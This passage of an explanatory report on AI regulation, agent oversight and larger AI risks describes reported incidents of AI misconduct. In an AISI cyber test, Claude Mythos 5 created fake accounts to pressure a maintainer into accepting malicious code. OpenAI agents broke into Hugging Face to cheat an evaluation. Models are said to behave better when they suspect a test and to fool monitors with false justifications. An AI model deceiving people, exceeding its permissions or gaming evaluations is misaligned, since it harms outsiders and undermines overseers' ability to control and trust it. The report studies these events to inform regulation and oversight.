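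Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, so referrals alone would not have been enough in his case. The duty to prevent dangerous answers matters more, but the law leaves operators considerable freedom in how they meet it. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

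The main federal law on AI-made sexual images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after Grok generated large numbers of such images. An earlier start would have helped some of the victims, but each would still have had to find the image and report it first.

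President Trump has opposed strict regulation. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A June 2026 order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The federal government can evidently control a model without an AI statute, but it has used that power for national security reasons, not to protect chatbot users or people depicted in deepfakes.

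### Britain's missing AI bill

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls British law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the others. They can't test a system before release or block one that is too dangerous, and developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). The committee also says that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

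British law applies mostly when somebody puts a system to use. The committee's most important finding for generative AI is that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find or prevent faults.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital buys an AI scribe under a contract that limits the supplier's liability to £50,000 per claim. A fabricated note leads to injuries to two patients, and each wins £1 million from the hospital. Correcting the fault beforehand would have cost the supplier £200,000 and saved £2 million in compensation. But the supplier pays only £100,000 towards the two claims, so it loses less money by leaving the fault alone. The hospital would have saved money by paying for the correction, but it can't retrain the model and may not know about the fault.

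The committee's proposal would require every company in the chain to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on its role and on how serious the risk is. This allows for developers' fair objection that they don't know every use of their models, and that a hospital knows its own patients and staff.

The committee's 20 recommendations include a dedicated AI bill, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on very powerful systems that could escape human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Some of the evidence behind these proposals concerns facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners, which don't require generative AI. This is a reason to check each proposed duty against the kind of system it would cover, though it doesn't weaken the argument for a coordinating regulator.

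The government's reply was due on 14 November. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 17 November and posted on the group's website on 1 December, complained that none had appeared. Ten people signed it, mostly leaders of organisations such as Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and Privacy International. They ask the prime minister for a bill that

- puts binding duties on companies at every stage, from development to use
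- bans AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights
- creates an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratifies the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed
- contains no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The signatories worry that the silence reflects a government that overlooks human rights. The silence is weak evidence of that, because the reply was only three days late when they wrote. The government's delay in legislating is better evidence, since it announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models and there is still no bill more than two years later.

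### Whether rules have changed anything

Nobody can say whether Article 14 or the New York and Illinois laws on powerful models reduce harm, because none of them applies yet. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the disasters it addresses are so rare that a year without one would be little evidence that it works.

Legal pressure has probably changed what some companies do. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and access returned about a month later, after OpenAI added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after families sued and regulators raised concerns. These changes in conduct closely followed the legal pressure, but they don't show how many people avoided harm.

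Other rules have had little visible effect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit of them. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can say that a recruiter makes the real decision and publish nothing, a loophole that Wilson and colleagues warn about.

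Harm may fall after a rule takes effect for reasons other than the rule. Judges have fined lawyers for false citations since 2023, but Charlotin attributes the recent fall in cases mostly to better AI. A convincing test would compare similar places with and without a rule, using records that don't depend on what journalists notice. The American state laws take effect on different dates, which could make such comparisons possible if the states collect the data beforehand.

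People can also evade rules. Critics of Britain's Online Safety Act say that children can get round its age checks with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A witness told the Joint Committee that most children who report seeing harmful content weren't looking for it, according to Computer Weekly. A rule that some people evade can still protect children who aren't trying to get round it. For the same reason, the EU's ban on nudification apps could do some good even if determined users still find them.

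### The case against more rules

The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 in costs per system for certain high-risk uses, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. That is 5% to 8% of yearly revenue for a start-up with one product and €500,000 in revenue, but less than 0.001% for a company with €5 billion. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement delayed the requirements without fixing this.

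Such costs can help the largest companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. They tended to keep the biggest ones, such as Google, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Both overall effects faded by the end of the year. A privacy rule can therefore work and still favour large firms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly avoid this problem by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

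Free speech is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech, including parody. A law that makes companies liable for whatever a chatbot writes could also lead them to block lawful conversations about suicide, sex or politics. Free speech is a much weaker objection to a rule requiring a housing office to show its caseworkers the file.

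Legislators also struggle to keep up with the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Companies operating in many countries face different rules in each, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology firms told the Joint Committee they would welcome more consistent global standards. The committee proposes putting broad principles in the statute and the details in codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster. This would help with new technology, but the EU's missing standards show that the details can also arrive late. A duty to measure how many errors reviewers catch would go out of date more slowly than most rules, because it doesn't depend on which model made the errors.

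## AI agents that act between human checks

An AI agent may act on its own mistake within seconds, whereas a wrong summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, which gives a reviewer a chance to catch it. The agent works in a loop in which a language model picks an action (such as opening a file or sending an email), other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. One instruction can start hundreds of actions, and the person who gave it may look at only a few.

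Agents are also taking on longer tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that in its cybersecurity tests, the length of task that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Unless the deployer adds checks, an agent on a longer task takes more actions between human decisions.

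### Paying a week's invoices

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account, and tells it every Monday to pay the week's invoices. A bookkeeper supervises it.

| Stage | What the agent does | Where the bookkeeper could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Nothing yet | Decide which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend |
| 1 | Reads suppliers' emails and copies the amounts | Read the emails too, which repeats the work |
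| 2 | Updates a supplier's bank details if an email announces a change | Ring the supplier before approving the change |
| 3 | Matches invoices to orders and prepares payments | Compare the payments with the orders |
| 4 | Sends the payments | Approve them first, or cancel them if the bank holds them for a while |
| 5 | Emails the suppliers and files the invoices | Approve the drafts, since nobody can reliably recall a sent email |

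A fraudster posing as the company's paper supplier emails to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent treats the email as genuine and updates the record. At stage 4 the bookkeeper sees a request to pay the supplier £8,400. The name and amount match a real order, so the bookkeeper approves the payment, and the money goes to the fraudster. The bookkeeper checked the payment, but the agent had made its mistake two stages earlier.

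If the agent asked for approval before every action, 60 invoices a week with about five actions each would produce 300 requests. At 30 seconds per request, the bookkeeper would spend two and a half hours a week reviewing them, and the change of bank details would be just one of them. If the agent asked only about new bank details and payments above £5,000, and there were ten of those a week, the bookkeeper could spend 15 minutes on each without spending more time overall.

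Agents are harder to supervise when several of them share a task. If one agent reads the mail and another sends the payments, the second may receive only the first one's statement that the account number is correct. The two agents then agree, although neither has checked the number with the supplier.

### How approval becomes routine

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to judge the agent's work while doing their own. To judge a request properly, they need to know the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, but the record of all this grows faster than they can read it. After approving many routine requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

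The paper connects this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. Tired users approve confident, simple plans quickly, so training could favour plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

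Most of the evidence is indirect, because the paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. The most relevant study it cites found that experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites users' own accounts of losing concentration, and an early finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though essay writing is a poor guide to supervising agents. The evidence for lost skills is as limited here as in medicine. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it happening with a deployed agent.

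The paper also gives no figure for how often users approve agents' requests, though such a figure would be hard to interpret by itself. If one of the company's 300 requests is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.7% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. It would be more useful to know whether people spend less time on each request as the day goes on, or whether they catch errors the company has planted. The paper recommends both measures, but warns that employers could use the data to monitor staff for other purposes.

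The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but people could still adapt by learning which requests for authorisation deserve attention, and companies could stop sending them the rest.

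Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper argues that this is partly right, but that explanations can be wrong and tired people don't read them closely. It also expresses doubt that training will make oversight unnecessary, since much of that training relies on the approval of the same tired people.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't get the models in this configuration.

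In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and acted outside the test in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to accept it. Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so its run still had effects after it ended.

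The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data transfers until the morning of 28 July. It then ended every run within an hour. AISI had the authority and the means to stop the agents earlier, but it did not know it needed to because it was not monitoring the test as it ran. The maintainer stopped the attack, despite never having agreed to supervise AISI's agent. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

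In August AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm, and in October AISI (2026) said the incident had caused none. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in an assessment published the same day, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic did not play down the incident, although a developer has an obvious interest in doing so.

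AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the agent's behavior. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in other runs it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly but still acted against outsiders.

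Anthropic also found four incidents in tests built by one of its partners. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had opened the connection on purpose. In his view, the common factor in the incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

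### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the test. When an agent's record grows too long, software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation that couldn't reach the internet.

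With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. AISI notes that operators would often put such a ban in their own instructions to the model, where it might work better than in a summary.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. A supervisor who asked the same question would have received a correct, reassuring answer while the attack continued. An agent's opinion of its own plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it does.

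When Mythos 5 did answer that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. In some answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing the task and so favoured reasoning that let the model continue, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

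### Whether newer models behave better

In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack. The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier, because in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a blocked connection, rather than harm to outsiders.

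The improvement in Anthropic's newer models could come from better training, but these models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much each cause contributed, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it would treat a company's real mailbox.

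GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. But models can also mistake real work for a simulation. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model believed it was in a simulation.

### What misuse could do to a company network

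The agents in July went beyond their instructions, but a criminal would tell an agent to attack and approve each step. Requiring the user's approval would therefore not protect anyone from such an attack. AISI's latest result on simulated company networks gives an idea of what such a person could achieve.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described tests on a network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended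 network.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If every run cost the same, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $50,000.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. A real team might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off its access. The result is therefore better evidence about a company that doesn't monitor its network at night than about a well-defended bank.

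Safeguards also make a difference when they are on. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, though OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Anyone who downloads a model can remove such limits. AISI found that leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that they might not repeat the latest jumps. If downloadable models do keep pace, companies have only months to prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

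### Safeguards that need less attention

Software can check far more actions than people can. After its own incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 years of full-time work. OpenAI monitors complete agent runs, including the model's written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

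A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can miss misconduct that the model falsely justifies. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's false justifications made its actions look legitimate. A simpler check, such as software that holds any payment to a new account number, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for the payment.

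Limits on what an agent can reach work even if its reasoning is wrong and nobody is watching. In July, a list of approved download sites could have let the agents get their tools without letting them contact strangers. AISI already used such controls in its other tests and is now building them into its cyber tests, where staff will have to justify internet access. However, an agent with fewer permissions can do less, and a test with less access may underestimate what a model can do. Limits also need to cover totals, because a cap of £500 per payment still allows 200 payments, or £100,000.

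Deployers can make some actions reversible by delaying payments, saving emails as drafts and keeping copies of deleted files. The malicious code in July did no damage partly because it remained a proposal until a maintainer accepted it. But nobody can take back a confidential file once a stranger has read it, so a person's approval is most useful before irreversible actions such as sharing one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends grouping related actions for review by someone who doesn't benefit from approving them. At the company with the invoices, the agent could prepare all the payments, the bank could hold them until the next day, and software could block any new account number until the bookkeeper had phoned the supplier. The fraudulent email would then have led to a phone call on Monday, before any money left the account.

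## What larger harms are expected, and how strong the reasons are

A company can hold an agent's payments overnight while a bookkeeper phones the supplier, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the agent for. Human-rights groups expect companies and governments to drop such checks as AI becomes more capable. Their argument, pieced together from several statements, runs like this:

1. People who check AI already fail to stop harm.
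2. Organisations will give more capable systems more decisions, at greater speed and with fewer checks.
3. Competition rewards companies for releasing products early.
4. Courts and regulators usually act after the damage.
5. AI will therefore do more harm unless governments regulate it.

### Who makes the argument and what they want

In *Pandora's Box*, a 2023 Human Rights Watch interview, the organisation's programme manager Anna Bacciarelli warned that people could put far too much trust in chatbots, and said that competition was causing a race to the bottom among companies. She saw generative AI largely as an extension of problems the organisation already knew, such as surveillance and discrimination. She wanted governments to turn the UN Guiding Principles into binding law for all technology.

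Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman put more weight on uncertainty in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*, an Amnesty International opinion article from the same year. They recalled that hardly anyone had foreseen Meta's part in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and asked AI companies to start human rights due diligence "before it's too late". They did not ask for a ban, though Amnesty has since called for one on products that depend on bulk scraping.

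In November 2025, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that human rights could be "the first casualty" when large companies introduce generative AI, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025). He named privacy, political participation, free expression and work as the rights under threat, and said that AI without safeguards could become a "modern-day Frankenstein's monster" (Space Daily). In February 2026, he spoke mainly of inequality and bias, as Sharma reported in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026).

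By 7 September the rights chief was calling advanced AI a possible "existential risk to humanity". *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (Raja, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Gizmodo linked the escape to a real incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It linked the blackmail to an Anthropic experiment on 16 models, not to a real-world case.

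Türk did not explain how AI could threaten humanity's existence. A spokeswoman for his office said failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such disruption could be terrible without coming close to causing human extinction.

A week later he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the countries that host the leading companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the models can do, and make human rights due diligence compulsory (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)).

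On 29 September a group of civil society organisations and experts went further and called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI". Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives their number as more than 60. The text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). It asks governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models, companies to stop at once, and investors to pause funding. The halt would last until five conditions are in place:

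- independent certification before release, including effective ways to contain a model and shut it down
- disclosure of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental due diligence, backed by civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment
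- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. A company would struggle to tell from this whether the moratorium covers its model. The definition is also a poor match for the harms they say are already happening, which include mass fraud, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Much older models can clone a voice or turn a photograph into a fake nude, so halting the newest ones would not stop most of the fraud and sexual abuse now committed with AI. The signatories also claim more about job losses than the payroll studies support. The moratorium makes most sense for harms that only the most capable models can cause.

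### Testing the steps

There is good evidence that human checks fail, from invented precedents in court to the school in Minab, though not always. A volunteer or employee who knows the material can still catch a dangerous mistake, as the maintainer who refused Claude Mythos 5's malicious code did.

Whether organisations will hand more decisions to AI depends on the field. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the use of AI lags far behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous. The American military is a counterexample, since Maven supported more than 1,000 strikes in a day. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but unevenly, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin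 America.

The prediction that there will be fewer checks is more doubtful, because organisations often add checks after a disaster, as Centcom and OpenAI both did this year. But if the volume of work grows faster than the staff, people will check a smaller share of it without anyone deciding to check less.

Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers could each test a new model for another month. Each developer's extra testing would prevent $400 million of harm to other people, for which it would otherwise pay $80 million in compensation. A developer that waited alone would save the $80 million but lose $300 million in sales to its rival, so each releases its model without the extra testing. If a rule makes both wait, neither loses sales to the other, and the public avoids $800 million of harm. The rule is worth having as long as a month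 without the new models costs customers less than $800 million.

This helps explain why people in the industry ask for government action. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some companies do slow down on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

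Competition can also make products safer if customers notice the fault and dislike it. For example, newer models hardly ever invent references. Competition works badly against flattery, which users tend to like, and against harm to strangers, who aren't customers.

Remedies tend to arrive late. The EU's duties for human overseers in hiring and credit won't apply until December 2027, and the American duty to remove fake nudes began four months after Grok flooded X with them. Some remedies come earlier. A Chilean court ruled on Google's data centre before construction, and the Irish regulator obtained promises before companies trained on private messages.

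The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument because it doesn't follow from the rest. If models make fewer mistakes, harm can fall even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. Charlotin's count of court cases with AI fabrications fell during 2026, although most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI.

A more capable model gives a criminal more help, and a more capable agent pursuing a goal its user didn't intend can do more damage before anybody stops it. Greater capability is therefore a better reason to expect more serious cyberattacks than to expect more false citations.

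### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

The 2023 texts offer some evidence of how well human-rights groups foresee harm. Their predictions have no dates or numbers and often use the word "could", so the verdicts below involve some judgement. The last prediction is from Amnesty and the others are from Human Rights Watch.

| Prediction or warning in 2023 | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
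| Models trained on web data will reproduce its inequities | Image generators and chatbots have repeated stereotypes about sex, skin colour and caste | Came true |
| People will trust chatbots too much | Physicians and recruiters followed bad advice in experiments | Came true |
| Chatbots could influence court decisions | A Georgia judge relied on two nonexistent cases, and appeal judges suspected AI | Probably, at least once |
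| Competition leads to a race to the bottom | X released an image tool with weak safeguards, but other companies added protections | Partly true |
| False content could have devastating effects on elections | Fakes are common, but none of the published figures shows a changed result | Not so far |
| A chatbot could contribute to a suicide | Families have sued, but the effect on the number of suicides is unknown | Can't be judged |
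| Fakes will hinder human-rights investigations | Fakes are easier to make, but their effect on investigations is hard to measure | Can't be judged |
| Marginalised communities will suffer most | Girls appear in nearly all AI-made abuse images with a recorded sex, but most other harms lack comparable data | Partly true |

The risk of a race to the bottom on safety is the hardest to assess. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which seems to be evidence against such a race. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and publishing a framework doesn't ensure that a company's products are safe.

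Neither text mentioned fake sexual images, fraud or AI agents that attack strangers, which are now among the best-documented harms. These omissions support Campbell and Kleinman's point that technology often does damage nobody foresaw, and they suggest that today's list of expected harms may also be incomplete.

### Surveillance and manipulation

Governments have long been able to record more calls and messages than their staff could review. Listening to a million hours of calls would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. A language model can transcribe and translate them in far less time, then pick out people who criticise the government. The officer who receives the list of names can't practically check how the model selected them, and will never see the conversations it didn't flag.

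The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, say that AI systems are already enabling mass surveillance. UN experts on business and human rights want governments to set red lines against mass surveillance, predictive policing and live remote facial recognition, according to ReliefWeb. But facial recognition and most predictive policing don't require generative AI, and there is much less public evidence about governments using language models to read people's messages. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance shows that it wanted to make that choice itself, but isn't evidence that anybody used Claude for such surveillance.

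A sceptic could add that surveillance depends more on law than on software, because a court can forbid a government to collect the messages, and that police need officers to follow up on the names they receive. But people who think a machine reads everything may stop criticising the government even if the police never contact them.

In June 2026, the UN human rights office asked states not to use AI in policing, border control, welfare or military work where they can't effectively reduce the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. This precautionary rule would put the burden of proof on governments, which is reasonable when the people under surveillance can't find out enough to complain.

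A chatbot could manipulate someone through conversation, because it can adapt its arguments to that person, answer objections and continue for months. Bacciarelli worried that chatbots impersonating historical figures or officials could produce text that whitewashes atrocities. The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is better than the evidence that this persuasion does damage. Chatbots shifted some voters' views in experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, but those voters had agreed to the conversation.

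Companies that run popular chatbots already have a willing audience. If one of them gave its model a slight preference for one political party, individual users would probably not notice, because each sees only their own conversations. The Dutch data protection authority's check on voting advice suggests that researchers could detect such a preference by asking the model the same questions from many accounts.

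### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

To break into a network, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and use the access to reach other machines. Skilled people used to need days or weeks for this. AISI's tests on simulated networks showed that an AI agent can now do all of it in some conditions.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI tools in cyber operations, though this comes from analyses by AI companies, which mainly see their own customers. Domino and Weedon describe the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the platform to collect data that would help them cheat on an evaluation.

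The main reason to doubt that cyberattacks will rise is that defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. A large bank may be able to keep up, but a hospital with two IT staff may take months to install a fix, and an attacker needs only one machine that the hospital missed. Of all the larger harms, a rise in cyberattacks has the strongest evidence, because models have already shown the necessary skills and downloadable models are only months behind them. How much money and how many lives would be lost is much less certain.

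The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a novice actually succeeding. A novice would still need a laboratory, materials and practice, which a model's advice doesn't supply.

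Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps dangers like these as a series of steps from hazard to harm. A made-up example shows why this is useful. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of finding a workable method, a 5% chance of then producing the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The whole plan succeeds with a probability of

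0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.25%

If a model raises the chance of finding a method to 80%, the overall chance of a successful attack rises to 2%, eight times what it was without the model. The attacker would still fail 49 times out of 50, but a single success could kill a great many people. If the attacker has no realistic way to produce the agent, the model's advice makes no difference. Governments can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model, for example by requiring suppliers of genetic material to screen their orders. Such measures matter most for downloaded models, because users can remove the safeguards.

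Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The UN's measure of severity gives weight to irreversible damage, so by that measure biological weapons justify earlier action than most other risks.

### Loss of control

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings, warned in a November lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

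The danger starts in training, where developers reward a model for high scores and it may learn to fool the grader instead of doing what people want. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, also reports this concern from the lectures. Fooling the grader does limited damage while the model only answers questions. If developers then let it write code, run experiments and train its successors, each generation could be more capable without being more trustworthy. At some point people might be unable to follow the work well enough to correct it, or the systems might be able to prevent them from switching anything off.

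Some early steps towards larger harms have already happened. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Gizmodo reports that Claude left its tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may release a model without knowing what it can do. The legislators behind three American state laws on powerful models called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

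These incidents are still very different from a takeover. The agents seemed to be trying to get test answers or a protected piece of data, and AISI shut its runs down within an hour of noticing a problem. The incidents show at most that developers don't fully control what their agents do and sometimes notice problems late.

Domino and Weedon object that stories about runaway machines also hide human decisions. The independent investigation into Hugging Face described several design and configuration choices that contributed to the July incident, although it treated governance as outside its scope. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May. If staff had stopped the experiment then, the incident might not have happened. Christiano could accept all of this and still argue that human mistakes are why a more capable agent would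 be dangerous.

### Christiano's forecast, Amodei's plan and the sceptics' reply

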